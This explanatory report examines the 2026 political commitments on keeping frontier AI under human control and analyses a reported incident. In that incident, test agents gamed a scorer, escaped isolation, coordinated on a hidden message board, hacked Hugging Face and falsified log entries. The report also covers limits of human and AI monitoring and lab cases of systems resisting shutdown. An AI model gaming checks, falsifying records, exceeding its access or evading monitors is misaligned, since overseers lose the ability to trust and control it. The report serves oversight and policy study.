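# Keeping AI development under human control and guided by international consensus: what the commitments mean in practice

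## What have governments and companies promised?

In late 2026, heads of government, the United Nations (UN) and several of the largest AI companies issued public texts about keeping AI under human control. Four of them contain the main commitments: A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September; the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September; the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November; and the call that the UN and Barbados issued from Bridgetown on 23 November. All four are political documents, not laws.

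Their main subject is frontier AI, which usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps with little or no human input. For example, it might spend hours repairing a faulty program without the user approving any of the changes. A frontier model today may be ordinary in a year. The term also doesn't cover every source of risk. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told the podcast host Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, and not only in a few laboratories in the United States and China.

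A run of incidents in the summer prompted the texts. In July OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times recounted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development. Gill counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly that month, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

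### The Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched their appeal while world leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. Stubb's office published the text, which is less than a page long, as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but it does not define direction, oversight or control. It also says that the development and use of AI must comply with international law.

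The first request is for companies to write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, meaning tests by people whom the developer does not control and who have enough access to judge the risks. The second is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and on evaluators they trust. The third is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". This institution could set standards, enable verification (checks that do not rely on a party's own word), and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance that triggers a stated duty.

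The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because only a government can make testing compulsory for a developer that doesn't want to do it. A company can adopt a rule that it will test every model before release, then drop the rule when a competitor gets ahead. The leaders do not commit to legislating in the Call, and they do not name the thresholds. Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the statement creates no UN agency or global testing regime, and that governments would still have to negotiate all of that. The signatories also do not ask anyone to slow down.

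Counts of the signatories differ. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed at launch, according to the Finnish-language announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission rather than a country. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*; the extra country may be a late signatory or a counting error. The Call stayed open to other leaders, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit Gill put the total at 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

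The initiative is European, but its list also includes Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, alongside European countries such as Germany and Spain. The countries where most frontier developers work were missing at launch. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absent. The United States and China were meanwhile pursuing their own talks on AI safety.

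The central sentence is unlikely to explain those absences, because its language is older than the Call and China's government helped spread it. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of Chinese policy under which developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Two weeks later 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories used more guarded wording, naming "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk. The Chinese, US and EU authorities had therefore supported the principle three years before Stubb and Støre restated it. The Call added the list of requests, and a government can accept the principle without wanting to join a new institution or have foreign evaluators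 inside its companies.

### The White House Accord

Eight days after the Call, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official usage. The term therefore now covers AI in general in official American usage, whereas most writing on AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability. The order also called for a proposed federal definition of SI within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

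The companies commit themselves to four layers of control, which IANS set out in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do during training and deployment, and whether it is aligned, that is, whether it pursues the goals its developers meant it to have. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access in ways nobody intended.
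- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff repair what is broken.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process, receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems in them.

The design resembles financial auditing in large companies, where internal controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board all serve as checks on the accounts. But listed companies are legally required to have their accounts audited, and auditors follow common accounting standards when deciding what to look for. The Accord has no equivalent of either. Business Standard noted that it provides for no common auditor appointed by government and no single method of testing; the companies agreed instead to meet regularly and work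 out standards and best practices among themselves. Two auditors could therefore pass two companies on different grounds, and a customer would have no way to compare the results.

The Accord's stated purpose is also narrower than the Call's. The four steps should give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended". In context, that means as intended by the company that made it. A model that does exactly what its developer wants would meet that standard even if governments and the public had no say, whereas Stubb and Støre's sentence is about human control in general. The Accord is also not an international document. At the same event, Trump presented the technology as a contest with China that would have "a winner and a loser".

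Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Several executives who came to the White House that day did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD. The signatories say that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they will carry out the steps whether or not the law comes to require them.

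### The Paris Call

France had not joined the Call for Control at its launch. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron convened a separate meeting, held partly by video, with about fifty participants. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, officials of the UN and the OECD, and executives of seven AI companies. The executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The French presidency's English version of the resulting declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens by stating a shared interest in advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

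This is the most detailed of the four texts. Governments, developers and researchers agree to set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They want to build it on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government bodies that test AI already share methods. Evaluators are to examine malicious uses, especially in cybersecurity and with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical materials, as well as loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether that work needs its own cooperation mechanism.

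Developers promise measures that an outsider could in principle observe. They commit to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems, enable qualified independent experts to evaluate those systems, set up mechanisms for interrupting their operation, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. This may turn out to be one of the more consequential commitments, since liability rules would give victims grounds to sue.

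Much depends on terms that the signatories have not yet defined. If developers alone decide which results are sensitive, they could keep embarrassing ones out of the public repository. A mechanism of interruption could be a switch that stops one conversation or a procedure that halts every copy of a model in every data centre. Libnanews (2026) observed that the Élysée communiqué contains no timetable or system of sanctions. It also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that at least one participant interprets "common framework" loosely.

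The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together commitments from companies for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That is true only in a narrow sense, because 16 companies had already made safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The number of adherents has grown a little since the meeting. Just before the Bridgetown summit, Gill spoke of 17 states and 10 developers. In a video message to the summit, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX. A country and a company may have joined in between, or Gill may have been counting states and developers while Macron was counting people. Microsoft had sent its chief executive to the White House but did not sign the Accord. It took part in Paris and, according to the Élysée, signed the declaration.

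### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, and Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Trump and Xi have reached their own understanding on that subject. The summit resulted in an appeal by the two hosts to UN member states for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework.

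Guterres listed six elements for the global AI safety framework, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure on which to build their own safety institutions, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. In his opening speech, Guterres likewise spoke of making national approaches compatible through comparable assessments and common terminology, and said he was not seeking a single model for all, as WAM reported in *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

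The UN chief made his request more urgently to the summit than to reporters. He asked states at the summit "to develop within the next year" a framework backed by independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close, he told reporters he was calling on member states "to begin discussions". The first version amounts to a deadline in November 2027, which his successor would have to press for, while states could satisfy the second with a single meeting.

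Neither is binding on any state. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the closing statement as a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has also proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI expertise, aiming for about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but the hosts named no donors. The lack of committed funding affects safety as well as development, because a country without engineers or computing power cannot test the models its citizens use. Gill cited figures from the World Development Report 2026 showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

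At Buckingham Palace on 4 December, King Charles III presented ten principles that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to draw up. Under these principles, humans remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, and prudence at the frontier of AI is common sense. The principles are a statement of values. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped to run the discussions, said they do not prescribe a regulatory system, according to the Khaleej Times report *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

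### Five questions to ask of a promise

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Binding law is a rule enacted by a legislature, or a treaty ratified by states, that some authority can apply to a party against its will. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A voluntary commitment depends on the company's willingness to keep it, so its wording matters more.

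Verification is separate from legal force. States have made binding treaties that provide for no inspectors, and a company can admit inspectors without any law requiring it. Verification also differs from independent evaluation, although the texts put the two close together. An evaluator who tests a model can report that it helps design a pathogen, but no test of that model can reveal whether the developer has a second, more capable one that it has shown to nobody, because that is a question about the developer's conduct.

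These distinctions reduce to five questions: who is bound, what they are bound to do, by when, who checks, and what happens after a breach. An outsider who has all five answers can tell whether a party has kept its word. The answers for the four texts are as follows.

| Text | Who is bound | To do what | By when | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Nobody; leaders address companies, governments and UN members | Test models before release; share incident reports; explore an international institution | *Empty* | *Empty*; a future institution might "enable verification" | *Empty* |
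| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies, by a promise without legal force | Run internal controls; have an internal team and an outside auditor check them; put a board committee in charge | *Empty* | An outside auditor or evaluator, with reports to the company's own board | *Empty* |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Signatory states and developers, by a promise without legal force | Developers: disclose known risks, admit outside experts, set up means of interruption. Governments: protect whistleblowers, clarify liability | *Empty* | Qualified independent experts, whom the signatories do not name | *Empty* |
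| Bridgetown call, 23 November | Nobody; the hosts address UN members | Begin talks on a risk management framework | Within a year, in Guterres's speech | *Empty*; the framework itself should have independent oversight | *Empty* |

The last column is empty, as expected for voluntary texts. The missing dates may do more harm. Suppose a developer that signed in Paris in November still has no working way to interrupt its models by the following summer. It has not broken its commitment, because it never said when it would have one, and it can describe the work as under way indefinitely. The signatories could easily have set a date, and a journalist with no legal powers could then have checked whether they met it.

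The Accord and the Paris Call provide better checks than the other two, since both bring in outsiders. But outsiders invited by a company see only what it chooses to show them, unless someone has set the terms of access beforehand. The Call for Control asks for such terms with the phrase "sufficient access", but doesn't specify what they should be.

A defender of these texts could fairly say that they were not written to meet the table's criteria. Leaders who want thirty governments to agree on a text within weeks do not start with penalties, and the signatories of the Accord say themselves that their steps might become law. General promises can also give legislators a draft, and give a company's own employees something to hold their managers to. That is a reasonable case for the texts as a beginning, but it depends on somebody filling in the table's cells later. Two people at Bridgetown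 had proposals for the last cell. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. Mottley said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that the terms of sale should let her government cut off a model it has bought. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 inhabitants and may not be able to get a seller to agree to such a clause, but if it did, the clause would bind the seller in a way that nothing in the four texts does.

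## What does it mean for humans to control an AI system?

If Barbados got the clause Mottley wants, her government could switch off a model it had bought. It still couldn't correct a wrong answer the model had given a taxpayer, and it would have no say in what the seller trained next. People call all three of these powers control, and the texts of autumn 2026 promise human control without distinguishing between them.

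In the narrowest sense, humans control an AI system when a person can approve, change or reject a single output before it takes effect. A loan officer who can overrule a credit score has this control over the application in front of her. But she can't fix the scoring model, so it may make the same error with an applicant at another branch.

Controlling a running AI system means being able to watch it, limit what it can reach and halt it. By 20 July, OpenAI had halted the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack, so it was able to stop its agents once it chose to. But no human had directed the agents' individual steps, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

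Control of the development process covers what a company trains, how it trains it, and when it stops training or releases the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, keeps this control over its next model but cannot recall copies of the published one that others have downloaded.

In the widest sense, human control means that the public controls AI companies through legislation, courts and regulators. The European Commission, for example, can fine a developer. The prospect of a fine may make a company more careful, but it would not have enabled an official in Brussels to halt a test in OpenAI's data centres. Conversely, if a company answered to nobody, it could own a perfectly obedient model that only the company controlled.

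### The Hugging Face incident

There are several detailed accounts of the July hack besides the Panel's brief. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, and OpenAI wrote a technical report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

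The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another. About 95 per cent of those that later took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks unintentionally had no solution by the prescribed route.

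Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They left messages for one another in a software service they all used, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to find clues to how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

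Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the agents' improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the activity continued until the shared service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI tightened its controls over the next two days and resumed the tests on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI staff connected the intrusion to the agents only after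 another alert on 19 July.

In a passage of the brief that Common Dreams quoted, the Panel lists the layers that failed: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The failure of response is harder to excuse than that of the barriers, because the agents got through the barriers using flaws that the software's maker did not know about. The alert of 27 June worked, and it reached people who could have recommended a halt. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant, even after the breakdown in early July.

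OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, disagree about how far the case generalises. OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. Bengio says it is not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. A footnote in METR's report gives his view some support: several OpenAI researchers said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done the same. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, because that was outside its remit.

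### Directing, constraining and stopping

In the announcement of its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on directing, constraining or stopping a system. A developer would need different equipment and a different test for each of these three actions.

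Directing a system means giving it a goal and having it pursue that goal within the rules that came with it. Writing the instruction is easy, but the developer also needs a training process that rewards following the rules even when breaking them would score higher. Each ExploitGym agent was instructed to use one specified flaw and told that any other approach would fail. METR found that the agents discussed this rule extensively and went to enormous effort to get round it, so a clearer instruction would probably not have helped. The Panel distinguishes ordinary error from misalignment, which is the capable pursuit of a wrong goal. Making a system more competent can often reduce ordinary errors, but it can make misalignment worse.

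A developer could test direction by giving agents tasks that they can't finish within the rules, as ExploitGym did by accident, and counting how many report failure and how many cheat. It would have to test groups as well as single agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised in their logged reasoning that it was outside their task. Even a good result would be inconclusive, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to Rudaw, the Panel wrote in its preliminary report of July that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will not violate instructions.

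Constraining a system means limiting what it can reach, whatever its goal turns out to be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that researchers understand too little about how a model's abilities and inclinations lead to loss of control, so it focuses on factors outside the model, such as its intended use and the environment it runs in. A developer needs to give each agent only the access its task requires and build barriers that don't share a weakness. It can test those barriers by having skilled attackers, human or AI, try to break out. The tests need to be repeated, as OpenAI acknowledges in its list of lessons, because engineers keep changing the environment and accidentally open new gaps. Constraints can also make agents less useful. OpenAI's agents had access to the shared service because they needed to install software for their work.

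Stopping an AI system requires a complete list of running copies and a person with both the authority to halt them and a rule for when to do so. OpenAI began shutdowns on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. To measure this delay in a drill, someone could name a model without warning while an observer times how long it takes to shut down the last copy.

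The Panel's preliminary report describes laboratory tests in which AI systems overrode their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such resistance did not cause the summer's delays. The systems halted when OpenAI's responders tried to stop them, but by then the attack had been over for a week. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

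### Where the human stands, and what she understands

Engineers often describe control by a person's position relative to the loop in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system can take it. A human on the loop lets the system act by itself, but supervises it and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. OpenAI's on-call staff went from being on the loop in June to being effectively out of it by the second week of July, though nobody had decided to make that change.

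These labels don't tell us whether the person understands what she is supervising. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven addressed this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, and they wanted to give it a definite content. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if it issues from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. They adapted this into two conditions:

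- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** an investigator must be able to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

A system can meet both conditions without a person present. A self-driving car, for example, might meet them with nobody in the driver's seat. Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee that either condition is met, since that person could be a clerk who clicks "approve" on every file.

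The July agents failed the tracking condition. Hugging Face belonged to somebody else, but this obvious human reason not to break into it made no difference to what most of them did. Whether the tracing condition was met is less clear. OpenAI has answered for the incident, but the condition requires a person who understood the system, and the relevant knowledge was scattered. One team had seen message-board activity in May, responders saw it again in June, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not know its significance in July. An outsider can identify the responsible company without finding anyone who was in control in this sense.

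Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does not fully settle whose reasons a system should track when the developer's differ from the public's. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* raises a related objection to the Panel's July report. It argues that focusing on what a system can do draws attention away from who built it to do those things, and that saying humans do not control these systems excuses the humans responsible. This is a fair warning about the phrase "loss of control", which can make a decision to resume testing on 7 July sound like an event nobody chose. But it doesn't make the definition wrong, because a system can be beyond its operators' control as a result of their own choices, and the tracing condition requires an investigator to look for those choices.

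The European Union has put parts of this into law. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Where software identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

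Article 14 therefore covers single decisions and running systems. It would have done little about the Hugging Face agents, because it applies only to listed high-risk uses and the Act exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a system on the market, as with OpenAI's internal model. The European technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery had already written in a brief on AI agents that the Act only partially addresses the risks of systems that interact with one another and can operate beyond meaningful human control (ACM Europe TPC, 2025).

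### How much does a human reviewer add?

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a suitably equipped person will catch a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1990s, and the results are not encouraging.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

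Professionals also defer to wrong suggestions from automated systems. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of images when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the very experienced still fell from 82 to 46 per cent. A clinic would not tolerate a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so we can't infer from this study how often radiologists are misled in practice.

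The remedies in Article 14 have a mixed record. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice from the aid, but no less likely to miss events it failed to flag. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure. The Act requires two people to check a match separately, which might work better than having them sit side by side.

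In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and the person overseeing it takes the blame when it goes wrong. Green proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the task and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency adopts the algorithm.

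However, some reviewers do catch errors, and researchers know something about when. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child neglect see a risk score from an algorithm. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas the students and radiologists mostly lacked a source of information apart from the machine. In a further experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants also showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy.

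A third condition is that the reviewer can follow the work well enough to judge it. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when the human was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. A reviewer may also be there to refuse something that the machine does competently but shouldn't do at all. But a reviewer who can't follow the work is poorly placed to refuse, and frontier models are overtaking their reviewers in one field after another.

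This reply only partly answers Green, and he could accept most of it. Someone has to arrange independent information, accountability and competence in advance, which is his point about institutions. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had independent information and correctly identified the source of the activity. A written rule that any unauthorised contact between sealed-off agents halts the run would have left them no decision to make. It would also have stopped some harmless runs, and a company in a hurry has to be willing to accept that.

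### Reading 70,000 messages

If OpenAI had assigned one person to read everything on the message board at one message a minute, the 70,000 messages would have taken about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. The agents posted them in about five days, an average of nearly ten a minute. Keeping up would have required ten people reading round the clock, which means a staff of thirty working eight-hour shifts. A minute per message is also optimistic, because about 6,000 of the items were files and the rest were in a dense shorthand that METR found difficult to interpret without extensive context.

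The agents' full transcripts are far longer. METR had about 1,300 of them, and many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work, to read them all.

Human monitoring could still have detected the attack. METR estimates that about 60 per cent of the traffic on the afternoon of 11 July concerned it, so someone who drew ten messages at random, and understood what she was reading, would have had about one chance in 10,000 of missing it. Sampling works badly, however, for rare events and long records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries so that the log showed a different action from the one they took. An inspector would have to read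 42 transcripts in full to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one of those, which would take about 2,100 hours at the same speed.

The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious trials. In the cases it saw, the agents' logged reasoning about altering transcripts was always about deceiving the automatic scorer, never people. That matters for judging how sinister the behaviour was, but a human reader still can no longer trust the log as a record of what happened.

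METR's investigators had so much to read that they delegated most of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They reported that the model made errors they didn't catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR saw no sign that its AI reviewers were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they were. Developers who propose to use AI to monitor AI will face the same difficulty every day, with less time than METR had to look for mistakes.

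### What the Panel concludes

The Panel's main finding is that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable and better at hiding what they do. Three conditions for loss of control occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson from the brief is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. If so, better barriers will help only until agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

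The Panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor estimates its probability or timing. It also does not take this uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but makes no recommendations.

Evidence on the more serious concern is still limited because nobody outside OpenAI has traced the behaviour to its source. METR's review did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that the review was not a root-cause investigation, as METR had stated explicitly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced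 the misconduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects that such an investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company.

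## What would control over development require of an AI company?

By the time outside researchers can examine a model, its developer has usually decided to train it, chosen which behaviour to reward and let its own staff use it. Control over development would require someone at each of these points to have good evidence about the risks and the authority to stop. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing during the Hugging Face crisis, is a well-documented example, because the company published three accounts of its development between 7 August and 1 September 2026.

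### From a training plan to a release

A company's executives decide to train a frontier model when they commit computing power to it, often for months. They can't test the model before it exists, so they rely on forecasts from smaller ones. Outsiders rarely learn of the plan, though a developer that intends to offer a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will take more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval to start training.

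A model first learns to predict text. Later it goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. During RL, the model may run code and use tools before it has finished its safety training, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that replaced this approach. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to a series of AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, the alert goes to the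 safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 27 June the presumption had been the opposite, and the on-call staff let the run continue. The July agents work so fast that an hour is still a long time. The monitoring also uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to cut it back, and outsiders would probably not notice.

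Developers also use models internally before release, and they never release some of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks at this stage. For the study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

During development, the company compares the model with its capability thresholds. OpenAI sets two, High and Critical, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm from inside the company. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can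 devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction.

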